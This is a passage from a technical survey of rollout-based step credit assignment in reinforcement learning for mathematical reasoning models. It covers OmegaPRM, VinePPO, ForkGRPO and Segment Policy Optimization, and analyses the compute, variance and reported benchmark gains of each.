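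|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Math-Shepherd, published labels | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Brute force with Gemini | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| PRM800K, human labels | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| OmegaPRM, binary-search labels | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

OmegaPRM's labels gave the best result in every column, beating even human labels, but the margins are small. Luo and colleagues highlight a rise from 51% to 69.4% for Gemini Pro on MATH500, but 51% is the accuracy of a single attempt. Plain voting already reaches 67.2%, so the reward model adds 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. The advantage over brute-force labels is also 11 problems for Gemini, and 15 for Gemma.

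### When a test sends the search the wrong way

Binary search requires a single switching point, with success possible before it and impossible after it. Logical correctness has this form by definition. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, counts a prefix as wrong if it contains any error, so every longer prefix is wrong too. But rollouts measure whether the model can still reach the answer, which it sometimes can after a mistake.

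Sun and colleagues show a solution in which rollouts still reach the correct answer after an obvious error in step 6. They inspected 1,000 steps, and some of the incorrect ones also had at least one successful rollout. A single success sends OmegaPRM's search past the real error. If the model recovers from an error 10% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds in 57% of tests at k = 8, according to the previous section's table.

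The problem is probably worse for models that reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that longer responses contain more reflection and revision, so the model may contradict what it wrote earlier. Errors that the model routinely corrects do not create a switching point.

The opposite mistake occurs when a prefix is sound but all eight rollouts fail, which has a probability of 43% if each rollout succeeds 10% of the time. The search then moves left, away from the error. No later test can reverse this, so the search ends by labelling a correct segment as incorrect. The next table shows how these mistakes accumulate over four tests if the error is equally likely to be in any of 16 segments and the model never recovers from it.

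| Success rate before the error | One test misses a sound prefix | Whole search finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 30% | 6% | 89% |
| 10% | 43% | 38% |

Luo and colleagues reduced both kinds of mistake by filtering the questions. They ran 32 rollouts on each question and removed those that the model always or never solved. But a question with a 10% success rate has a 97% chance of passing this filter. The selection formula helps more because it directs later searches to prefixes from which the model usually succeeds, where a test seldom misses a correct answer. However, the model is also most likely to recover from an error on the questions these prefixes come from.

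As with Math-Shepherd's hard labels, raising k solves only one of the two problems. Reducing the 43% to below 5% takes 29 rollouts per test, but each test would then have a 95% chance of missing an error that the model repairs 10% of the time. The threshold that Sun and colleagues use avoids this conflict.

### Varying the rollouts by prefix

In September 2025, Ma and colleagues introduced Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, described in the previous section. It keeps OmegaPRM's tree but replaces the fixed k with between 6 and 32 rollouts per prefix, depending on the uncertainty there.

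To decide when to stop sampling, the method sorts the first six rollouts into three groups by their length and the model's confidence in them. It computes an uncertainty for each group and continues sampling while the uncertainty is high. The final estimate weights each group's success rate by its number of rollouts, which equals total successes divided by total rollouts. The grouping therefore affects only how many rollouts the method runs.

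The method also changes the order of the search, favouring prefixes with few visits early on and those with high values later. It explored 14 to 16 prefixes around intermediate values and 8 to 10 around extreme ones. Generating about 200,000 training examples took roughly a week on four Nvidia A800 processors.

Ma and colleagues compare their allocation with a fixed 16 rollouts per prefix, which they attribute to earlier work including OmegaPRM. However, Luo and colleagues used eight for OmegaPRM. Compared with eight, the new method's minimum of six saves at most a quarter of the rollouts at any prefix, and uncertain prefixes get about 20 each, or 2.5 times as many. The method mainly moves rollouts to where they improve the estimate most. Ma and colleagues do not report how the method's total token use compares with OmegaPRM's.

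The resulting reward model performed well at guiding other models. When it guided GLM-4-9B in beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the best, GLM-4-9B scored 20.3% on the competition benchmark OlympiadBench and 19.2% on OmniMATH, compared with 19.6% and 14.8% with a Math-Shepherd reward model. The new reward model's results on MATH500 are harder to interpret, because Ma and colleagues state that their training examples came from MATH500 and GSM8K problems.

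### From labelling steps to training on searches

OmegaPRM runs once to produce labels for a reward model. Researchers have also tried to train the reasoning model on the searches themselves, which requires much larger trees. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted the training data to include dead ends so that a model could learn to search within its own response. They estimated the value of each state with 128 rollouts from Gemini 1.5 Pro. One tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100, and took as long as half an hour to build, partly because of request rate limits.

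This estimate comes from one hard problem and covers a complete search, not a single step label. For 300-token solutions, 100 full OmegaPRM searches would take about 480,000 tokens, roughly a fortieth of the estimate. The 128 rollouts per state account for a factor of 16 in that difference. That many rollouts were useful because Gemini solved the problem in only 8 of 128 attempts. At that success rate, eight rollouts from the bare question would all fail 60% of the time.

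The search remained inefficient even with more rollouts. The tree contained many repetitions, and the search even backtracked from states with an estimated value of 1.0. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the bonus for exploring less-visited states. They made the search more direct by always extending the state with the highest value, and they recommend training a model to predict the values instead of running rollouts each time.

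*DeepSeek-R1* recounts that DeepSeek had tried a tree search with such a learned value model. The researchers prompted the language model to divide its answers into tagged steps and used a pre-trained value model to guide the search for correct answers. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so they limited how often the search could extend each state, but this limit could trap it in poor solutions. Training the value model to judge single steps was also difficult, and its errors affected every choice in the search. They concluded that tree search can help a finished model answer questions, but that using it to improve a model over repeated rounds remained a significant challenge.

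DeepSeek's search did not estimate step values by rollouts, although this account is sometimes taken as evidence that step values take too much compute. The search failed because the substitute for rollouts, which needed less compute, was inaccurate and because the tree could not be wide enough. Rollouts would have addressed the inaccuracy, but with compute use closer to Xiang and colleagues' figure. DeepSeek did cite compute as a reason for abandoning process reward models, whose benefits it found limited compared with the overhead they added to large-scale training. It gave no numbers for either attempt and cautioned that its failures do not mean the methods cannot work.

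*DeepSearch* (2025) later made tree search work during training, at a much smaller scale. It reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours.

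## Fresh rollouts at every training update in VinePPO

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM run their rollouts once, to label training data for a reward model. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) runs them during reinforcement learning. At every update, it takes the responses the current policy has just written, samples new continuations from the end of each step, and uses the results to decide how strongly to reinforce that step. The estimates always describe the current policy, and there is no reward model or critic to train, but every update needs a new set of rollouts.

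### The vine method in TRPO

The idea is older than language models. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The paper describes two ways of collecting training data. The "single path" method runs the policy from start to finish and credits each action with the reward that followed it. The "vine" method, named for the branching shape of its trajectories, first runs the policy to produce a few trunk trajectories. It then returns to some of the states along them, tries several actions from each, and follows every action with a short rollout.

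For the same number of action-value samples, the vine method has much lower variance, because it compares actions from the same state. Schulman and colleagues reduced the variance further by using the same random numbers for all the rollouts from a state. But the method needs far more simulator calls, and it works only where the system can return to an arbitrary state, which rules out most physical robots.

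Better estimates did not always produce better policies. Both methods solved all the robot tasks. On seven Atari games, the vine method scored much higher on Breakout (34.2 against 10.8) and Q*bert (7,732.5 against 1,973.5), tied on Pong, and scored lower on the other four. Schulman and colleagues ran each method only once per game and warn that scores vary substantially between runs.

Language models remove the second drawback, since returning to a state only requires feeding a prefix back in, but the first remains. In TRPO, the policy learns from the alternative actions it tried at each state, whereas in VinePPO it learns only from the trunk and the branches are used only to estimate values.

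### One update

VinePPO keeps PPO's training procedure and replaces only the critic's value estimates:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the software splits each one into steps.
2. From the bare prompt and from the end of every step except the last, the policy writes K rollouts.
3. The average score of the K rollouts becomes the value estimate for that prefix. After the last step, the value is simply the response's own score.
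4. The differences between neighbouring estimates give the step advantages, and every token in a step gets that step's advantage.
5. PPO updates the policy on the original responses, and the software discards the rollouts.

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran nine rollouts per step (K = 9) and used 512 responses per update, eight for each of 64 problems. If each response has ten steps, it needs 90 rollouts, so one update needs about 46,000 rollouts. The model is not trained on any of these rollouts.

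The gradient is unbiased however small K is. Each step of a finished response contributes its estimated advantage multiplied by g, the direction that makes the step's tokens more likely. Once the response exists, g is fixed and only the rollouts are still random. The average of K rollout scores has the true step value as its expected value. The estimated advantage is the difference between two such averages, so its expected value is the true advantage, and the step's expected contribution is the true advantage multiplied by g. Raising K only reduces the variance.

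This argument holds only if the rollouts are separate from the response they measure. Suppose a system saved compute by counting the response's own score as one of the K scores for the bare prompt. A successful response would then raise its own baseline, and the average update for the first step would shrink by a fraction 1/K.

The argument also depends on the update being proportional to the advantage. PPO usually takes several optimisation steps on each batch and stops reinforcing a token once its probability has changed by a set amount. The sign of the advantage determines whether that limit applies to an increase or a decrease. The update is therefore exactly unbiased only for the first step on each batch, and from the second step onwards an estimate with the wrong sign can do harm that does not average out.

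### Slower updates, but fewer of them

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested two models trained on mathematical text, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and GSM8K. All methods trained on the same number of responses, not counting VinePPO's extra rollouts. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and the other baselines on both datasets. At the same training accuracy, it also had higher test accuracy than the others, so its advantage did not come only from fitting the training problems faster.

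The table compares VinePPO with PPO. The updates and hours refer to the point where VinePPO matches the best accuracy that PPO reached.

| | RhoMath 1.1B, four A100s | DeepSeekMath 7B, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Slowdown per update | 4.75-fold | 1.87-fold |
| Reduction in updates | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Time saved, calculated from the rows above | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
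| Time saved, as reported | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |

With the larger model, VinePPO needs about 36 updates for every 100 that PPO needs. Those 36 updates take 5.8 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for PPO's 100, in line with the reported saving.

The figures for the smaller model are inconsistent. If PPO needs 100 updates and 2.2 hours, VinePPO needs 11 updates, which take 1.2 hours at 380 seconds each. For VinePPO to be three times faster with nine times fewer updates, each update would have to take 240 seconds. The time per update may have changed during training, or the reported maximum may come from a different dataset or run than the timings. VinePPO is faster either way, but the published update times support a speedup of 1.9 times.

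### How 50 times the tokens becomes twice the time

For a 300-token solution with ten steps and K = 9, the first section's formula gives about 50 times as many extra tokens as the solution contains, but the measured updates were only two to five times slower.

The main reason is that generating responses of this length takes up little of a PPO update. At the first section's speed of 30,000 tokens per second, 512 responses of 300 tokens would take about five seconds. The rest of the 312-second update goes to other work, chiefly training the policy and the critic, and to delays such as waiting for the longest response. The systems in the first section that spend most of their time on generation write much longer responses. At the same speed, VinePPO's 7.6 million extra tokens would take 253 seconds. The measured difference was 271 seconds, so the token formula is about right, but the part of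 the update that it multiplies by 50 is very small.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a similar result. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, compared with two for reading or writing it. Suppose PPO trains both the policy and the critic twice on each response. Suppose it also reads the response once with each of them and once with a frozen copy of the starting model, which it uses to limit how far the policy drifts. Each response token then takes 32 operations per parameter, including two for writing it. VinePPO drops the critic's 14 and adds 99 for rollouts, for a total of 117, or 3.7 times PPO's. If the software reread every prefix instead of sharing it, the ratio would be about six.

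Generating the rollouts also uses the hardware more efficiently than generating the original responses. Each of the eight processors gets only 64 of the 512 responses, and has fewer to work on as the short ones finish. With 46,000 rollouts queued, the software can start a new one whenever another ends, which keeps the processors full until only the last few rollouts remain.

The two slowdowns differ mostly because PPO's own update times differ. VinePPO added about the same time to each update for both models, 300 seconds for the small one and 271 for the large one, though on different hardware. But PPO's update took only 80 seconds for the small model. The slowdown ratio depends heavily on how long the rest of the update takes, so faster training software that left generation unchanged would increase VinePPO's slowdown even if its rollouts took no longer.

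### Testing the critic against 256 rollouts

The critic takes less compute per update than rollouts do, so comparing the two methods also requires knowing how accurate the critic is. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 rollouts from each of a set of prefixes and used the averages as reference values. They compared the predictions of PPO's critic and VinePPO's estimates with these values.

For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, VinePPO's errors followed the variance formula, with the widest scatter around a value of 0.5 and almost none near 0 and 1. The critic, by contrast, often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded and low values to prefixes from which it almost always succeeded. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training, while VinePPO's stayed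 between 70% and 90%.

The results of that test depend as much on the prefixes as on the methods. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of 1/9. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both fail. For any true value between 0.05 and 0.95, an estimate from nine rollouts passes at most 39% of the time. An overall accuracy of 70% therefore requires that at least half of the prefixes had true values within 0.05 of 0 or 1. On most prefixes of this kind, nine rollouts give about the same estimate as two or three would.

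A harder test, closer to what training needs, compared alternative next steps from the same prefix. The critic was barely better than chance at picking the best step, and VinePPO was much better. A critic can look fairly accurate on average by learning which problems are easy and still be of little use for comparing steps.

The critic's estimates also became less accurate later in the response, while VinePPO's became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble each other enough for the critic to rely on memorisation, while later prefixes vary more and require it to generalise. VinePPO's estimates improve because the outcome is more settled by the later steps. Rollouts from those steps are also the shortest, so VinePPO's most accurate estimates use the fewest tokens.

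These results concern PPO's ordinary critic, and a later section covers newer designs. Rollouts are still the standard for judging critics. *TPPO* (2026), for example, samples rollouts at fixed fractions of each response to estimate the values that a PPO critic is supposed to predict at those points.

### One, three, nine or more rollouts

K = 1 is already unbiased, so the reason to use nine rollouts is to reduce noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared K = 1, 3 and 9 on RhoMath 1.1B, and accuracy improved with each increase. The variance that the rollouts add to the update is a third as large at K = 3 as at K = 1, and a ninth as large at K = 9. Going from one rollout to three removes 67% of the variance at K = 1. Going from three to nine removes another 22% of it but requires three times as many additional rollouts.

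All three settings ran for the same number of updates, which favours the largest K. If the extra 300 seconds per update shrank in proportion to K, an update would take about 180 seconds at K = 3 and 113 at K = 1. A run with K = 3 could then make about twice as many updates as one with K = 9 in the same time. Whether it would perform better depends on how much of the total noise comes from the rollouts, because a larger K does not reduce the noise from the choice of problems and responses.

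Jia, Zhou and colleagues reported more direct measurements of accuracy in *FORKGRPO* (October 2026). They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a row of masked tokens and can fill them in any order, but they made it write from left to right so that resampling from a prefix works much as it does for an ordinary model. On GSM8K, with responses of 256 tokens, they ran 32 rollouts from each of a set of prefixes. They then drew smaller samples from the 32 and checked how closely the sample averages matched the full average, and how often the two gave the same sign for the difference between neighbouring prefixes. Correct answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1, so halving an error in the average score gives the error in success probability.

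| Rollouts per prefix | Average error in mean score | As a success probability | Same sign of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 74.4% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 92.3% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 94.8% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that estimates stabilise at about eight rollouts. The table is encouraging for VinePPO's choice of nine, but probably too encouraging.

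The reference is an average of only 32 rollouts, so it estimates the success probability with a standard error of up to 0.09. The smaller samples are drawn from the same 32 rollouts. Because a sample of 16 makes up half of the reference it is compared with, its measured error is almost 30% lower than its true error.

The error at eight rollouts is also suspiciously small, at only about half the expected size. Error should fall roughly as the inverse square root of the number of rollouts. Starting from 0.29 at two rollouts, and allowing for the shared reference, it should be about 0.20 at four, 0.13 at eight and 0.075 at sixteen. The figures for four and sixteen are close to this. The apparent levelling-off after eight, which would not occur under the square-root rule, may therefore be an accident of the prefixes or samples used.

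Even with 92% agreement overall, eight rollouts can fail to detect small advantages. If two prefixes have values near 0.5 and the true advantage is 0.1, the estimate would have the right sign only about two times in three. The high overall agreement must come mostly from easier pairs, where the value changes sharply or nearly all rollouts have the same outcome.

Using eight rollouts per prefix, Jia and colleagues also estimate that 8% to 38% of the segments in failed responses raised the chance of success, and that 1% to 5% of those in successful responses lowered it. Uniform credit would train the model in the wrong direction on all of these segments. Most of the first range is above the 7.7% rate of sign disagreement, but the entire second range is below it and could be largely noise.

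Jia and colleagues also work out when separate estimates for each step are more accurate than one advantage shared by the whole response. The squared error of the separate estimates is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. A shared advantage has a minimum error that more sampling cannot remove, because the true advantages differ from step to step.

In the invented solution about the multiples of 2 and 5, the four steps have true advantages of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The best single number for all four is their mean, 0.15, which has a mean squared error of 0.0275. Separate estimates from nine rollouts per prefix have a higher error, 0.042, and it takes 14 rollouts per prefix to do better than the mean. But the best single number isn't known in advance. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO would give every step the score minus the prompt's value, which is 0.6 here. That gives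 a mean squared error of 0.23, and two rollouts per prefix are enough to get a lower error. Jia and colleagues point out that more accurate advantages do not guarantee better training.

The ForkGRPO method shrinks each estimated advantage, and shrinks it more the smaller it is relative to the noise expected from eight rollouts. An estimated advantage of 0.5 in success probability keeps 80% of its size, one of 0.25 keeps half, and one of 0.1 keeps 14%. This suppresses false credit, but it also biases the update. A kind of step that adds 0.1 each time would lose much of its credit, even though averaging over many such steps would have revealed its benefit.

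A faster version of ForkGRPO also varies the number of rollouts. It runs four from each prefix and adds four more only if their outcomes differ. If every rollout for a problem has the same outcome, it drops the problem from that update. In single training runs, these changes made the rollout stage 1.76 times faster and lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 90.3%. The speedup is plausible because many of VinePPO's prefixes had nearly certain outcomes. Stopping after four matching rollouts introduces some bias, because a prefix with a 10% success rate produces four failures 66% of the time and then keeps an estimate of zero.

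### Longer responses

Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which limits the cost by keeping the original responses short and by stopping rollouts that have gone astray. Even so, a response that used the full length in steps of 30 tokens would need about 160,000 extra tokens, eleven times as many as the 300-token example. At 16,000 tokens, the length of the first section's long case, a single update would need more than a day of generation on the same hardware, a much larger slowdown than twofold or fivefold.

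A defender of VinePPO could argue that each rollout might be more useful in long responses, because uniform credit is least informative there. The original experiments don't test this, and later work hasn't settled it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) counts VinePPO among a few methods with finer credit that show consistent improvements, but it bases this on published results rather than a new trial. Jia and colleagues used responses a quarter as long as VinePPO's limit. Segment Policy Optimization, the subject of the next section, estimates values at fewer points, and its developers consider VinePPO impractical for long reasoning.

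### Equal responses and equal compute

The timing comparison is only with PPO, but GRPO's updates should take less time than PPO's because it has no critic to train. One VinePPO update with the 7-billion-parameter model takes 583 seconds, in which GRPO could make at least 1.9 updates. VinePPO would take less total time only if it needed less than about half as many updates as GRPO, and the published times do not show whether it does.

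VinePPO uses far more compute per training response than GRPO, so comparing them on the same number of responses does not show which makes better use of compute. By the arithmetic above, GRPO needs about 18 operations per parameter for each response token, compared with 117 for VinePPO. With the same compute as VinePPO, GRPO could therefore generate and train on about 52 responses per problem instead of eight. The extra responses would also reduce noise, including the noise from sampling only a few solutions to each problem, which VinePPO's rollouts do not reduce. Without the division by the standard deviation, both methods estimate essentially the same average gradient, so the comparison depends on which removes more noise for the same compute.

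In VinePPO's favour, it reached PPO's best accuracy sooner and then surpassed it. Running PPO for longer would not have closed that gap if PPO's accuracy had peaked, but GRPO with six times as many responses might have closed it.

ForkGRPO provides a small test of this question. Jia and colleagues started from a trained model and ran ten more updates with each of several variants, using five random seeds for each. All the variants in the table scored 32 completions per problem.

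| Use of the 32 completions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 whole responses | 89.14 ± 0.38 |
| 8 whole responses, and 8 rollouts from each of 3 prefixes, used only to value segments | 89.45 ± 0.29 |
| The same rollouts, used only as training examples | 89.69 ± 0.21 |
| The same rollouts, used for both | 90.31 ± 0.06 |

The second row is the closest to VinePPO because its rollouts are used only to measure the steps of one response. It scored 0.31 points higher than using 32 whole responses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with five runs each, but it used about 19% to 28% fewer generated tokens. It also updated the policy on only one response per problem, so the value estimates compensated for leaving a great deal of generated text out of training. Training on the rollouts as well gave the clearest gain.

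The number of prefixes also mattered. With the total still at 32 completions and both uses combined, three extra prefixes with eight rollouts per group did better than one with 16 (89.36%), which gives more precise estimates, or seven with four (89.93%), which gives more estimates. Ten updates on short grade-school problems are weak evidence about a full training run, but VinePPO's own experiments do not include a comparison at equal compute.

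Discarding the rollouts is most wasteful on hard problems. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time from every prefix of a ten-step response, the response's 90 rollouts have a 60% chance of containing at least one correct solution, compared with 8% for eight ordinary responses. VinePPO uses that rare success to raise the estimate for one prefix and then discards the solution. If the success rate is zero, the rollouts do not help, because every estimate and advantage is zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) ran the released VinePPO code with K = 3 on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Neither VinePPO nor the other methods designed to give richer feedback got training started, but adding easier problems to the training set did.

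## Fewer points to value and rollouts reused in Segment Policy Optimization

VinePPO runs rollouts from the end of every line, even lines that could hardly have turned out differently, and then discards the rollouts. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat the number of starting points and the discarding of rollouts as separate problems. Their method, SPO, has two forms. SPO-chain, for short responses, still discards its rollouts but runs them from fewer prefixes. SPO-tree, for long responses, grows a tree of responses and uses the same tokens for both value estimation and training.

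### Boundaries at uncertain tokens

SPO-chain places segment boundaries using the probability the policy gave each token it wrote. Guo and colleagues call a token a *cutpoint* if that probability was below 0.9. In their main setting, a segment ends after every five cutpoints, so it can end in the middle of a sentence.

A token that the policy was almost certain to write cannot change the step value much. The value before a token already averages over the possible next tokens, so for a token with probability p,

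advantage = (1 − p) × (value after this token − average value after the alternatives).

The second bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the magnitude of the advantage is at most 1 − p. A token with probability 0.99 can change the value by at most 0.01, so an estimate of that change from nine rollouts on each side of the token would be almost all noise.

The same bound holds for a run of tokens if p is the product of their probabilities, so a long segment without cutpoints can still change the value a lot. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.21, and together they could change the value by up to 0.79. A low probability doesn't guarantee a change either, because the alternatives may only be different ways of saying the same thing.

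Guo and colleagues give an example in which a woman sells cypress, maple and pine trees to buy a cabin. The model multiplies the price of a maple by 600, the number of pines, instead of 24. The digit 6 was an uncertain choice, so a rollout from just before it could have avoided the mistake. The model makes the matching mistake with the pines in the next line, which contains no cutpoint. After the first mix-up the model was nearly certain to make this second mistake, and VinePPO's rollouts at the end of that line would have shown little change. The example also shows the method's weakness, because the first segment ends after "The total value of the cypress trees that she will" and its five cutpoints concern only the wording and the order of the trees.

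### How few segments are enough

Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K with intervals of 2, 5 and 100 cutpoints. For the same wall-clock time, an interval of 5 gave the highest accuracy, followed by 2 and then 100. By the end of training, an interval of 2 was slightly ahead of 5, and 100 was far behind both. The cabin solution has about 20 cutpoints, so an interval of 100 makes a response like it a single segment with a single advantage, much as in GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore comes from valuing a few prefixes inside the response, and valuing more than twice as many adds little.

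Segment Policy Optimization also compared cutpoint boundaries with line breaks and with three segments of fixed length. Cutpoint boundaries gave the best accuracy with the fewest rollouts. The three fixed segments needed more rollouts than an interval of 5, so that interval must produce fewer than three segments per response on average.

By the first section's formula, going from ten steps to three segments reduces the extra tokens for a 300-token solution by 64%, from 14,850 to 5,400. This is slightly less than the 70% reduction in prefixes because the bare prompt, which has the longest rollouts, is always one of the prefixes. Guo and colleagues' timings show that SPO-chain generates its batches faster than VinePPO, but they plot the times only as curves and give no ratio.

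SPO-chain reached 56.7% on the GSM8K test set, compared with 53.4% for VinePPO and 50.1% for PPO. Better boundaries do not explain all of this lead, because SPO-chain also changes the update. It applies a segment's advantage only to the cutpoints and leaves the other tokens out. Guo and colleagues tested this *probability mask* separately:

| GSM8K accuracy | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
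| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain, interval 5 | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Without the mask, SPO-chain is only 1.6 points ahead of VinePPO. The VinePPO figure comes from Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments. GRPO scored 1.1 points lower there than in Guo and colleagues' version, so different software may account for part of the 1.6-point lead. The results are good evidence that SPO-chain can value fewer prefixes without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence that its segment boundaries improve accuracy.

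The first row of the table is more relevant to the compute used to estimate step values. The mask needs no rollouts, yet it brings GRPO level with VinePPO. With its rollouts, SPO-chain scores 9.3 points higher than GRPO when neither method uses the mask, but only 3.1 points higher when both do. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask helps partly by reducing overfitting, since training no longer reinforces tokens that the model already writes with near certainty.

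With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain matched VinePPO using far fewer segments. These runs started with an interval of 10 and switched to 5 partway through. Accuracy kept rising after the switch. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that shorter segments help, but more training with the original interval might also have raised accuracy.

### Growing a tree

In SPO-tree, the policy generates six first segments of a fixed length from the prompt, then six second segments from each of those, and then completes each of the resulting 36 prefixes six times. This "6-6-6" tree contains 216 complete responses, and the checker scores them all.

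The software then works backwards, setting the value of each of the 36 prefixes to the average score of its six responses, and the value of each first-layer prefix to the average value of the six prefixes that branch from it. A segment's advantage is the value of the prefix it leads to, minus the average value of the six prefixes reached from the same starting point. This is the usual step advantage, because that average is also the estimated value of the starting point.

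Because each segment counts towards its own baseline, the average update shrinks by a sixth. The reduction is equal for every group in the tree, so it has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

The tree has 258 segments, and every segment with a nonzero advantage becomes a training example. Many segments have an advantage of zero. If a prefix has a value of 0.9, its six responses have a 53% chance of all getting the same score, in which case none of those six final segments is used. At a value of 0.5, the chance is 3%.

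Suppose responses are 150 tokens long and the first two layers have segments of 30 tokens, the segment length Guo and colleagues used for GSM8K.

| Layer | Segments | Tokens in each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Second | 36 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Last | 216 | 90 | 19,440 |
| Whole tree | 258 | | 20,700 |

Writing 216 responses separately would take 32,400 tokens, so the tree saves 36%. Separate responses would not give values for the inner prefixes, however. To estimate those from the same number of samples with separate rollouts, the policy would write:

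- the 42 inner segments, which take 1,260 tokens;
- 36 rollouts of 120 tokens from each of the six first-layer prefixes, which take 25,920;
- six rollouts of 90 tokens from each of the 36 second-layer prefixes, which take 19,440.

The total is 46,620 tokens, more than twice as many as the tree needs.

The tree saves even more tokens per training example. With five steps of 30 tokens and nine rollouts per prefix, VinePPO generates 4,050 extra tokens for each 150-token response. If it generated 20,700 tokens in total, it could train on about five responses, or 740 tokens of text. SPO-tree can train on any of its 20,700 tokens that have a nonzero advantage.

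### Most of the tokens are in the last layer

The last layer accounts for 94% of the tokens in this example, because responses share at most their first 60 tokens and the model generates the rest separately for each of the 216 responses. For a segment length s and a response length L, the tree needs 6s + 36s + 216(L − 2s) tokens, or 216L − 390s. Compared with generating 216 separate responses, this saves a fraction of about 1.8 × s/L of the tokens.

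Later branching therefore saves more. With segments of 50 tokens instead of 30, the saving rises from 36% to 60%, and with segments of 10 tokens it falls to 12%. For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues used segments of 600 tokens, which save 54% on a 2,000-token response and 27% on a 4,000-token one. On a 16,000-token response they would save only 7%, and one tree would take 3.2 million tokens. Longer segments would restore the saving, but then about the first 5,000 tokens of a response would all get the same advantage.

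Adding more layers to the tree avoids this trade-off. *GraphPO* (2026), which presents a method for merging similar branches of a tree, gives the example of a tree that splits three ways after every step. With five steps of equal length, the tree contains 243 responses but only 363 steps, 70% fewer than the 1,215 needed to generate the responses separately. However, each prefix just before the last step has only three samples.

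*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that tree methods generally take longer than generating the same number of tokens as parallel responses, because branches cannot start until the base responses are complete. SPO-tree avoids this delay by branching at fixed token counts. But its first layer has only six segments per question, or 96 for the 16 questions in an update, which may leave much of the hardware idle at the start.

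### Noisier estimates than the sample counts suggest

Each second-layer value is estimated from six scores, so its standard error is 0.20 if the true value is 0.5. Guo and colleagues argue that later prefixes need fewer samples because their outcomes are more certain. This is true near the end of a response, but in the 150-token example the second layer ends at token 60, when much of the solution remains to be written.

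Each first-layer value comes from 36 scores, which are not independent because they fall into six groups of six that share a second segment. Suppose a first-layer prefix has a value of 0.5 and the true values after its possible second segments have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the estimate is then (0.04 + 0.21/6)/6, or 0.0125, the same as for 20 independent rollouts. Separate rollouts would need about 35,100 tokens to match that precision, rather than 46,620, so the tree saves 41% of the tokens in this case instead of 56%.

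Estimates in different layers of the tree are also correlated. If a response reaches the correct answer by luck, it raises the estimated value of every prefix on its path, so all the segments along the path gain credit and their sibling segments lose some. In VinePPO, by contrast, an overestimate at one prefix raises the advantage of the step before it and lowers that of the step after it. The correlation does not bias the tree's estimates, but 258 advantages from one tree contain much less information than 258 independent ones. The errors average out mainly across questions.

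Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, compare sampling more prefixes for a prompt with sampling more continuations of each prefix, when advantages are divided by their standard deviation as in GRPO. To a first approximation, doubling the number of continuations per prefix halves the variance that sampling adds to an advantage. Adding more prefixes instead cannot reduce this variance below a certain minimum. The analysis assumes that the value estimates are independent, which is reasonable for segments that branch from the same point but not for different layers of a tree.

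In the example above, the true values of competing second segments differ by about 0.2, and estimating each value from six scores gives an error of about 0.19, almost as large as the differences the tree is meant to detect. Only widening the last layer, which already contains nearly all the tokens, would reduce this error. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies trees to models that use tools, also warns that a small number of rollouts in each tree can make the baseline unreliable. Its method compares responses across trees as well as within them.

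Guo and colleagues compared training with 4-4-4, 6-6-6 and 8-8-8 trees on GSM8K. With 150-token responses, these would take about 6,400, 20,700 and 48,200 tokens per question. Accuracy differed little for the same wall-clock time. The smallest tree led early, possibly because it got through more questions, and the larger ones overtook it later. Noisy values seem to be good enough at first, while more precise ones seem to become useful as training continues.

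### Many examples from one question

A batch of a few whole trees would contain hundreds of responses to each of a few questions, and the model could overfit to them. SPO-tree therefore stores responses in a *replay buffer* and spreads each question's responses over eight iterations, using at most 32 at a time. Each iteration adds trees for 16 new questions, so each batch draws on 128 questions.

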